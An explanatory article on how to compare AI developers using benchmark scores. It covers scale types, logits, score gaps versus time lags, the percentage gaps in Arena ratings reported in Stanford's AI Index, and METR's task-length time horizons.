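# Lags, Ratios and Ceiling Effects in Comparing AI Developers on Benchmarks

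## What benchmark scores measure and how two developers can be compared

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking them, that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and independent testers run many of the same tasks. Analysts use the scores to judge how far one developer is ahead of another, or how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are behind closed models, which a company offers only through its own service. The most direct comparison is the difference in points, such as the 8 points between 72% and 64%. Because a point doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability, forecasters also use relative measures, such as the follower's score as a fraction of the leader's, or the number of months by which the follower trails.

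*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from machine-learning and language-processing conferences, describes building a benchmark as turning an abstract phenomenon into concrete tasks and metrics that serve as proxies for a model's capabilities. A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which its scores support claims about that phenomenon. For example, a test of school algebra may have high construct validity for school algebra but very little for "mathematical ability".

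In the simplest design the score is the percentage of tasks that the model gets right. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, write it as an average. If s(z) is a model's expected performance on a question of difficulty z, and the benchmark has n questions with difficulties z₁ to zₙ, then

score = [s(z₁) + s(z₂) + … + s(zₙ)] / n.

The function s is a property of the model, but whoever wrote the test chose the list of difficulties, and a different list would give the same model a different score.

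### Equal steps in score, unequal steps in ability

Suppose one model improves from 50% to 60% on a benchmark and another from 89% to 99%. Both gain ten percentage points, but the first model's failures fall from 50 to 40 per hundred questions, while the second's fall from 11 to 1. If the questions still unsolved at 89% were the hardest on the test, the second improvement probably took far more ability than the first.

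If the last ten questions on a benchmark are near-copies of one another, a single new skill could be enough to solve all of them. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, raises this possibility for FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points there could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability or one new skill that solved 60 similar problems, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

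Benchmark questions are often unevenly spread in difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks. In ten of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the full difficulty range to be evenly spread. A small gain in ability changes the score a lot at difficulty levels where questions cluster, but a model can improve without any change in its score where there are no questions.

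### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The general theory of what can be done with such numbers comes from psychology. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) classified scales by how their numbers can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose. Apart from nominal scales, whose numbers are only labels, like those on footballers' shirts, there are three types.

| Scale | Permitted change | Examples | A statement that survives | A statement that does not |
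|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals | "A is above B" | "A is further above B than B is above C" |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive constant, then add any constant | Celsius and Fahrenheit; calendar dates | "The step from B to A is twice the step from C to B" | "A is twice B" |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive constant | Length, weight, periods of time | "A is twice B" | "A is 5", with no unit given |

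The resulting rule is to use only statistics that stay the same under every permitted change. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) argues that a conclusion about lengths should not depend on the choice between inches and centimetres, because both are equally legitimate.

A benchmark score can belong in two rows of the table at once, which causes a good deal of confusion. It is a ratio scale when it counts solved questions, since 60 solved is twice 30 solved, but it is at best ordinal when it measures ability. Stevens writes that if a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values, "it is not even an interval scale". Squaring every score on a leaderboard leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, and nothing in the scores shows that the original spacing is the right one.

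*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, combines 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, in an attempt at an interval scale. The zero and the unit are free choices, and the paper fixes both by reference to one of the benchmarks. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97, which is 74% as much. Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes the older model's score 87% of the newer one's. Both percentages depend on where the zero is placed, so neither is meaningful.

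Researchers disagree on how strict to be about this. Stevens himself saw little point in outlawing averages of ordinal data, since they lead to fruitful results in many cases, and asked only for caution about the conclusions. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) is stricter about tests of language models in which a judge marks each answer, for instance from 1 to 10. Leaderboards routinely treat such marks as interval data, and according to the paper, this causes systematic reversals in estimated effects that no amount of extra data can repair.

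### Odds, the logit and the logistic curve

One common repair is to stretch the score near its two ends. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p / (1 − p). The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. Going the other way, from a logit x back to a chance of success, gives the logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

which is S-shaped: nearly flat close to 0%, steepest at 50%, and nearly flat again close to 100%.

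The earlier improvement from 50% to 60% raises the odds from 1 to 1.5 and the logit from 0 to 0.41. The improvement from 89% to 99% raises the odds from about 8.1 to 99 and the logit from 2.09 to 4.60. That is a gain of about 2.5 logits, roughly six times the gain from the first improvement, though both are ten percentage points.

Logits measure ability only under an added assumption, which can be taken from item response theory, a family of statistical models used in educational testing. In its simplest version, the logit of a model's chance of answering a question correctly equals the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The gap between two models' scores then depends on the test as well as on their abilities. If two models have abilities of 1 and 2, they score 38% and 62% on a benchmark whose questions all have difficulty 1.5, a gap of 24 points. If the questions all have difficulty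 −1.5, the same models score 92% and 97%, a gap of 5 points. The weaker model has 61% of the stronger one's score on the harder test and 95% on the easier one.

The logistic shape is a convention, however. Ho and colleagues chose it for whole benchmarks because scores must stay between 0% and 100% and the transitions at either end should be smooth. Other S-shaped curves also meet these conditions. With the cumulative normal curve, the step from 89% to 99% is 4.3 times the step from 50% to 60%, compared with 6.2 times with the logistic curve. The correction is in the same direction with both curves, but its size depends on which one is used.

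The usable range of scores on real tests is also narrower than 0% to 100%. A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model can get in practice, which is often below 100% because some answers in the key are wrong. The floor is the score a model would get with no relevant ability, such as 25% from guessing randomly among four options.

### Score gap, score ratio and lag

In this invented example, two developers have tested their models on the same benchmark for two years. Each entry is the developer's frontier, the best score any of its models has reached by that month.

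| Month | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Score ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | unknown |
| 6 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 6 months |
| 12 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 6 months |
| 18 | 70 | 50 | 20 | 0.71 | 6 months |
| 24 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | 12 months |

The score gap is the leader's score minus the follower's on the same date. The score ratio is the follower's score divided by the leader's. The lag is the time between the leader and the follower reaching the same score. To find it by first crossing, take the follower's new score, look up the first month in which the leader had at least that much, and count the months in between. The follower reaches 60 in month 24 and the leader was there in month 12, so the lag is 12 months. When the follower reaches 50, in month 18, the leader has no entry of exactly 50, but it first stood above 50 in month 12, which makes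 6 months. For month 0 there is no answer, because the leader had passed 10 before the record begins. (One can also start from the leader's present score and ask how long the follower will need to get there, which may give a different number.)

On a chart of score against time, the gap between two developers is the vertical distance between their curves, and the lag is the horizontal distance. Statisticians used the horizontal distance well before anyone applied it to AI. Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, calls it time distance and recommends it as a complement to the usual vertical comparisons, partly because everyone understands units of time. Granger and Jeon (2003), in *A time-distance criterion for evaluating forecasting models*, applied the idea to evaluating forecasts.

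Over the second year of the table, the three measures give different results. The gap stays at 20 points. The follower seems to be catching up by the ratio, which rises from 0.67 to 0.75, but falling behind by the lag, which doubles. All three are calculated correctly, so choosing among them requires a reason from outside the table.

### Why a lag survives rescaling

One such reason is that the lag does not depend on how the test spaces its points. L(t) and F(t) are the leader's and the follower's frontiers at time t. For any score s, T_L(s) is the earliest time at which L(t) ≥ s, and T_F(s) is the earliest time at which F(t) ≥ s. The lag at s is T_F(s) − T_L(s).

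If we replace every score x with g(x), where g is any strictly increasing function, the order of the scores stays the same. So g(L(t)) ≥ g(s) holds exactly when L(t) ≥ s does, and the leader first reaches g(s) on the new scale at the same time as it first reached s on the old one. The same is true of the follower, so the difference between the two dates is unchanged.

The gap and the ratio have no such protection. The new gap, g(L) − g(F), equals the old one for every pair of scores only if g does nothing more than add a constant. The new ratio, g(F) / g(L), equals the old one for every pair only if g does nothing more than multiply by a constant. Squaring the scores in the table, and dividing by 100 to keep them between 0 and 100, gives this:

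| Month | Leader, squared | Follower, squared | Score gap | Score ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | unknown |
| 6 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 0.25 | 6 months |
| 12 | 36 | 16 | 20 | 0.44 | 6 months |
| 18 | 49 | 25 | 24 | 0.51 | 6 months |
| 24 | 64 | 36 | 28 | 0.56 | 12 months |

When the scores are squared, the gap that held steady at 20 points widens from 12 to 28. With square roots instead, it would narrow over the same months. The ratio of the follower's score to the leader's still rises here, but a strictly increasing change does not guarantee that. Converting the original scores to odds is also a strictly increasing change, yet the ratio of the follower's odds to the leader's falls from 0.44 in month 12 to 0.38 in month 24.

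Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, found the same problem in real data. They applied order-preserving rescalings to American children's reading scores and looked at how the gap between Black and white pupils changed from kindergarten to third grade. The gap did not grow at all on some scales, while on others it grew twice as much as on the published scale. Their example has two groups of twenty pupils and four possible results, a to d. In each group, two pupils get a and two get d. The other sixteen are split fourteen at b and two at c in one group, and two at b and fourteen at c in the other. If the results are scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the groups' averages differ by 0.6, or 0.73 standard deviations. Other scales that keep the order can give a difference anywhere from 0 to 1.20 standard deviations.

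Bond and Lang list three responses: keep to conclusions that hold on every scale, assume a shape for the distribution of the underlying ability, or tie the scores to an outcome that people care about, such as earnings. Lags are an example of the first. Lizka also recommends lags for comparing types of models, and suggests that ratios can cancel out dubious units. The proof supports this for lags on a common score. Ratios of two durations or two prices don't depend on the unit, because hours and dollars have a true zero. But a ratio of two benchmark scores, taken as a ratio of abilities, still depends on how the test spaces levels of ability.

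The proof covers only lags found by first crossing. Some analysts instead draw a straight line between two of the leader's releases to estimate when it passed the follower's score, and this estimate depends on the scale. In the original table, the line puts the leader at 50 in month 9, so the lag in month 18 becomes 9 months. On the squared scale, it is 9.3 months. Stevens called linear interpolation on ordinal data "wholly out of bounds", but the distortion here is small because the estimated date must fall between the two releases.

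Another shortcut is to divide the score gap by the leader's rate of progress. Ho and colleagues note that the ten best models lie within about 0.2 units of one another while the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year. They infer that the leading developers are within a year of each other, and more likely a few months apart. In month 24 of the invented table, the gap is 20 points and the leader has recently gained 10 points in six months, which gives a lag of 12 months. Squaring the scores makes the gap 28 points and the pace 15 points per six months, which gives 11.2 months. Because rescaling the scores can change the result, this method needs a true interval scale.

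### What the proof leaves open

A lag does not depend on the units of the scores, but it also does not measure the size of the difference between them. Six months behind is the same lag whether the leader spent those months on a trivial improvement or a huge one. Periods of time form a ratio scale, so a 12-month lag is twice as long as a 6-month lag, but the follower is not necessarily twice as far behind in ability. The same limit applies in education research to what Ho and Haertel call metric-free comparisons, which are also unaffected by rescaling. One of these plots the percentile ranks of one group against those of another. Bond and Lang construct a case in which this plot stays the same from one year to the next although the pupils in the two groups have learned different things. Whether the gap between the groups has changed depends on how much each step of learning is worth, a question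 the method was meant to avoid.

The argument also requires both developers to be scored on the same questions, marked the same way, throughout the period. In practice, they often aren't. Ho and colleagues note that the results they collected from outside sources generally did not use the same scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps) for every model on a benchmark. A better scaffold or a lucky run on a short test can make a crossing happen earlier with no change in the model. The function g must also be strictly increasing, and this condition fails once scores flatten out at the ceiling and stop tracking ability.

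The proof also doesn't help with choosing the benchmark. An average of several benchmarks counts as a common score once its weights are fixed, and no rescaling of that average changes the lag. But changing the weights can change the order of the models. Lizka describes one system that solves about 40% of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers and 20% of those in the harder Tier 4, and another that solves 60% and 5%, roughly the pattern of Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025. If the two groups of problems have equal weight, the second system leads by 32.5 to 30. If Tier 4 counts double, the first leads by 26.7 to 23.3. Even splitting a benchmark in half and including both halves in an average doubles its weight.

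If a single ability lay behind all the scores, every benchmark score would be an increasing function of that ability, and by the same proof the lag would be the same on every benchmark, apart from noise and the flat stretches at the ceiling and floor. Ho and colleagues found that a single number per model predicts individual scores well on most benchmarks, with some exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The team calls this weak evidence that the two companies optimize for different things. To the extent that they do, a lag between Anthropic and Google on coding measures something different from a lag between them on images, and rescaling the scores cannot convert one into the other.

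## Percentage gaps in Stanford's AI Index

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. One of the main findings of the *AI Index Report 2026* is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". The evidence is two ratings from Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

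Stanford HAI has used the same kind of percentage to measure the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. It put the lead at 8.04% in January 2024, 0.5% in August 2024, 1.70% in February 2025 and 3.3% in March 2026.

These percentages are score ratios in another form, since 1,503 divided by 1,464 is 1.027. Either model's rating can be the denominator, and the 2026 edition uses both. Claude Opus 4.6 leads the best open-weight model, GLM-5, by 49 points, which appears as 3.3% in the highlights (49 / 1,503) and as 3.4% in the main text (49 / 1,454). That discrepancy is harmless. A more serious problem is that a percentage of an Arena rating has no fixed meaning, because the ratings have no natural zero.

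### How votes become ratings

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a user types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the rankings.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo system in chess. Every model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

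P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

This is the logistic curve again, with powers of 10 instead of e. The textbook *Foundation Model Engineering* notes that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of about 91%. The fitting program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 75 of 100 votes against B, its odds are 3 to 1 and the best-fitting difference is 191 points.

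But the votes don't determine the ratings themselves. Ratings of 1,191 and 1,000 fit those 100 votes as well as 191 and 0, because each vote is a comparison and any constant added to both ratings cancels out. Arena multiplies its raw coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 to put them in the range of chess ratings, and calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation". Arena ratings are therefore an interval scale with an arbitrary zero, like temperatures in Celsius.

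The table shows what happens to the American lead when the same constant is added to every rating.

| Constant added | Leader | Follower | Score gap | Percentage gap | Leader's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 39 | 1.6% | 56% |
| 0 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| −1,000 | 503 | 464 | 39 | 8.4% | 56% |
| −1,425 | 78 | 39 | 39 | 100% | 56% |

All four rows describe the same votes. If Arena had added nothing to its coefficients, Stanford HAI's method would have given a gap of 8.4%, and probably no one would have called that "effectively closed".

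Readers have also mistaken the percentage for a gap in percentage points. The Next Web (2026) compared the 39-point lead with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points from 2023 and concluded that the United States now leads by "less than three percentage points". The 2023 figures are differences in the share of test questions answered correctly. Arena ratings aren't shares, so a 2.7% difference between two ratings can't be compared with the 2023 gaps.

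### Reading the gap as a win rate

The last column of the table means that, by the chess formula above, users would be expected to prefer Claude Opus 4.6 about 56% of the time in a direct contest and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview about 44%, with a tie counting as half a win for each. Arena's post about its coefficients, taken literally with natural logarithms, would make the same 39 points a 52% win rate, so the lead is small on either reading. It would take about 300 votes to distinguish a 56% share clearly from chance.

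Win rates therefore support the claim that the models are close, but only in how often users prefer them. Arena found in an early check that its ratings predicted the win rates between pairs of models "relatively well", which supports the formula but doesn't show whether the preferred answers were correct. Stanford HAI warns that voters may favour longer answers or a particular style. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that developers can test several private variants of a model on Arena, and that a high rating may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

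The win rate also depends on what people ask. Suppose half of the questions are so easy that both models answer them equally well and the votes split evenly. An overall win rate of 56% would then mean a win rate of 62% on the other half. A user who asks only hard questions would see a larger difference between the models than the rating suggests.

A narrow lead in votes can also coincide with a sizeable time lag. Epoch AI, using a scale built from many benchmarks, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

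### Ratios of successes and ratios of errors

Accuracy scores have a true zero when they count solved questions, so dividing one by another is legitimate. But error counts also have a true zero, and the ratio of errors can be very different from the ratio of solved questions. A model with 99% accuracy solves 1.02 times as many questions as a model with 97%, while the weaker model makes three times as many errors.

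The ratio of successes and the ratio of errors can even move in opposite directions. If the leader's score rises from 60% to 98% and the follower's rises from 50% to 96%, the ratio of their successes falls from 1.20 to 1.02, while the ratio of their errors rises from 1.25 to 2. An analyst could report that the gap had nearly closed or that it had widened, depending on which ratio they used.

The AI Index compares models with people by success ratio, giving the best model's score on each test as a percentage of the human score. A value of 105% means the model scored 5% above the human baseline. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), OpenAI's o1 scored 78.2% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, against 82.6% for human experts. The model therefore reached 95% of the human score while making 25% more errors.

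The choice of ratio depends on how much each success helps and how much each error harms. The ratio of successes is defensible when each success has value and a failure does little harm. If one model finds 4 of 100 hidden software flaws and another finds 2, the first is twice as useful to a security team that can quickly discard false leads. The ratio of errors makes more sense when someone has to correct each failure. If an office processes 10,000 forms, a model with 99% reliability leaves 100 mistakes to correct, and one with 97% reliability leaves 300. Errors matter even more when a job has many steps and all of them must succeed. If the chance of success at each step is independent, the first model finishes a 50-step job 61% of the time, and the second 22%.

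The ratio of two models' odds, as defined earlier, is the ratio of their successes multiplied by the ratio of their errors, which here is 1.02 × 3 = 3.06. In the simplest version of item response theory, that ratio is the same on every question, however hard. Two models with abilities of 1 and 2 always have odds that differ by a factor of 2.7. On questions of difficulty 6 they score 0.7% and 1.8%, and the ratio of successes is also 2.7. On questions of difficulty −3 they score 98.2% and 99.3%, so the ratio of errors is 2.7 while the ratio of successes is only 1.01. Under this model, the success ratio is therefore a fair guide to relative ability when scores are near the bottom of a test, and the error ratio is when they are near the top. In the middle, neither is enough by itself.

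Error ratios are unreliable when scores are close to 100%, though, because faulty questions add errors that aren't the models' own. Suppose 2% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, and two good models lose marks on all of them. If the models score 97% and 95%, the ratio of their errors appears to be 5 to 3. Without the faulty questions, it is 3 to 1. Stanford HAI reports rates of invalid questions from 2% on one mathematics test to 42% on another, GSM8K. The chart with those figures is labelled "Precision@50", which suggests that they are shares of the 50 most suspicious questions and that the rates for whole tests are lower.

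### What Bloomberg Intelligence's 6% is a percentage of

Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, publishes its own percentage gap between American and Chinese models. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* puts it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The article mentions LiveBench, a benchmark that combines several kinds of questions, but doesn't explain what the 6% is a percentage of. It could be a difference in percentage points, a fraction of the leader's score, or an average over several tests.

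According to 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news report, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4.1 Flash model in September. That model scored 81.1 on LiveBench, and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, which rounds to 2, or 2.8% of the leader's score, which rounds to 3. Bloomberg Intelligence therefore seems to be using a ratio of scores, and the June figure was probably calculated the same way.

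If so, this percentage has a firmer basis than the AI Index's, because a score of zero on LiveBench means no marks. DeepSeek's model earned about 3% fewer marks than the leader. It also lost 14% more marks, 18.9 per hundred against the leader's 16.6.

Comparing different months is harder because, as Stanford HAI notes, LiveBench's maintainers periodically replace its questions so that models can't have seen them in training. New questions may be harder or easier, and that alone can change a ratio of scores. The fall from 9% to 3% between May and September may be real progress by Chinese developers, but some of it could come from changes to the questions.

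### A precedent from schools

Education researchers have had this problem with trends for longer. Bond and Lang studied the reading gap between Black and white pupils using two surveys. The ECLS-K followed children who entered kindergarten in 1998, with a sample of 11,414 pupils. Every two years, the CNLSY tested the children of women in a long-running national survey. In both, the gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores in that grade.

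For each survey, Bond and Lang searched by computer for the order-preserving scales on which the gap grew least and most by third grade. They also looked for the scale on which early scores correlated most closely with later ones, as a less arbitrary choice. The table gives the gap's growth in standard deviations.

| Scale | Growth of the gap, ECLS-K | Growth of the gap, CNLSY |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.35 | 0.36 |
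| Chosen for least growth | 0.05 | −0.18 |
| Chosen for most growth | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Chosen for best prediction | 0.26 | −0.05 |

The range is so wide because kindergarteners and third-graders occupy different parts of the scale. In the ECLS-K, about 95% of pupils entered school with scores below the lowest third-grade score. A rescaling can therefore compress the kindergarteners' scores while barely changing the third-graders'. The same problem arises with AI benchmarks when the frontier moves quickly. If two developers go from around 20% to around 90% in two years, the early and late gaps between them fall on different parts of the scale, and whether the gap shrank depends on how a point on one part compares with a point on the other.

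Few people would choose the extreme scales in this study, which have long flat tiers separated by jumps. The scale chosen for prediction is harder to dismiss, and on it the CNLSY gap shrinks slightly, whereas on the published scores it more than doubles. In a follow-up, *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap was roughly constant across the grades. Converting Arena points into win rates similarly ties the numbers to something observable.

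### Percentage gaps as a record over time

Anyone can calculate a percentage gap from two published numbers. These gaps can be compared from year to year as long as all the ratings use the same scale with the same zero. The 2026 AI Index meets that condition for the following dates. The win rates are calculated from the point gaps with the chess formula.

| Date | Comparison | Score gap | Percentage gap | Leader's predicted win rate |
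|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Closed and open-weight | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| August 2024 | Closed and open-weight | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| February 2025 | US and China | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | Closed and open-weight | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| March 2026 | US and China | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

Here the percentages rank the gaps in the same order as the win rates do, so a reader can use them to see whether a gap has grown or shrunk. The percentage for a given lead has drifted slightly downward over the years because ratings at the top have risen. A 39-point lead is 3.5% over a model rated 1,100 and 2.7% over one rated 1,464, although the win rate is the same.

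Comparisons across editions are less reliable. For February 2025, Stanford HAI originally reported a top American rating of 1,385 and a top Chinese rating of 1,362, a gap of 1.70%. The 2026 edition lists ratings of 1,405 and 1,400 for the same month, a gap of 0.4%, and the leading model is OpenAI's instead of Google's. The newer ratings include Arena's "style control", which adjusts for features such as the length and formatting of answers. This adjustment may explain the change.

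This affects the open-weight series as well. Its figures of 8.04% and 1.70% come from the 2025 edition, and those of 0.5% and 3.3% from the 2026 edition. On a single scale, open-weight models did not fall further behind closed models between August 2024 and February 2025, although the figures in date order suggest that they did. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model rated 1,400 in the newer data, was open-weight, so the gap that February was at most 5 points, compared with 7 the previous August. The gap began to widen later.

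## Ratios of task length, compute and cost

Some measures of AI progress use a unit from outside the test, such as hours, dollars or arithmetic operations. These units have a true zero, which Arena ratings lack, so "twice as much" has a definite meaning. The best known of these measures is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

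### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and the longest task takes 30 hours.

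METR first pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can from the same instructions as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. For 21 of the original tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

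Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. If t is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The odds of success on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. A program searches for the h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

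The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's August 2025 time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. It also gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that estimate is not very trustworthy because, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring such high reliability would take many more very short tasks.

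A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with an error range of 166 to 240). The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

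In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and found a shorter doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (error range 107 to 161) and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the acceleration came from the choice of tasks, since the old set had given 165 days for models released since 2023. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%, which made the line between them steeper.

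METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

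### From a ratio to a lag

Suppose the leader's horizon is R times the follower's and doubles every D months. Going back D months halves the leader's horizon, and going back another D months halves it again. It takes log₂(R) halvings to bring it down to the follower's present level, so

lag = D × log₂(R).

With a four-month doubling time, a fourfold ratio is two doublings, or a lag of eight months. A ratio of 1.5 is 0.58 of a doubling, or 2.3 months.

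This is the backward-looking lag, or how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present horizon, which depends on the follower's doubling time. If the leader's horizon doubles every four months and the follower's every six, a fourfold ratio means a backward-looking lag of eight months and a forward-looking lag of twelve.

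The choice of doubling time matters a great deal. The table applies METR's published trends to the same ratios.

| Doubling time | Models covered | Lag at a ratio of 1.5 | Lag at a ratio of 2 | Lag at a ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to 2025 | 4.0 months | 6.8 months | 13.6 months |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 2.5 months | 4.3 months | 8.6 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 2.1 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
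| 89 days | Since 2024 | 1.7 months | 2.9 months | 5.8 months |

For estimating the lag between two current models, a recent doubling time makes more sense than the average since 2019, because the leader covered the distance recently. But a trend over a short period is estimated from fewer models. Where the leader's past horizons are on record, looking up when it first reached the follower's level (the first-crossing method described earlier) is safer than using the formula, which assumes steady exponential growth.

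OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 provide a rough check. METR published their horizons 112 days, or 3.7 months, apart. Their 50% horizons at the time were 92 and 137 minutes, a ratio of 1.49. With the 207-day doubling time, that ratio converts to 3.9 months.

At 80% success, their horizons were 20 and 25 minutes, so the ratio is only 1.25 and the lag falls to 2.2 months. The doubling time barely contributes, since Kwa and colleagues found 204 days at 80% and 207 at 50%. The lag changes because the models' slopes differ. If two models have the same β, the factor (1/4)^(1/β) cancels and their ratio is the same at every success rate, even though each model's 80% horizon is several times shorter than its 50% horizon.

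The differences between those slopes may be mostly noise. METR (2026) found that a version of the curve with one slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a version with separate slopes. If the models do share one slope, the 50% and 80% standards should give the same lag, apart from measurement error.

### Running out of long tasks

The fitting program can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails often enough on tasks of about that length. By early 2026, the best models were completing most of METR's roughly 230 tasks. None of those tasks took more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more.

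The error ranges grew accordingly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had just tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon as "at least 16 hours". Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five tasks were that long.

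The last column of this table gives each error range in months, using the 131-day doubling time. The first three rows are from January, before METR corrected a fitting mistake that had raised its horizon estimates for recent models.

| Model | 50% horizon | Error range | Width of the range in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 6 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 9 |
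| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 12 |

If a rival's best model had a horizon of exactly five hours when Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours, the lag would be about five and a half months. It would be under two weeks at the low end of Opus 4.6's range and 16 months at the high end.

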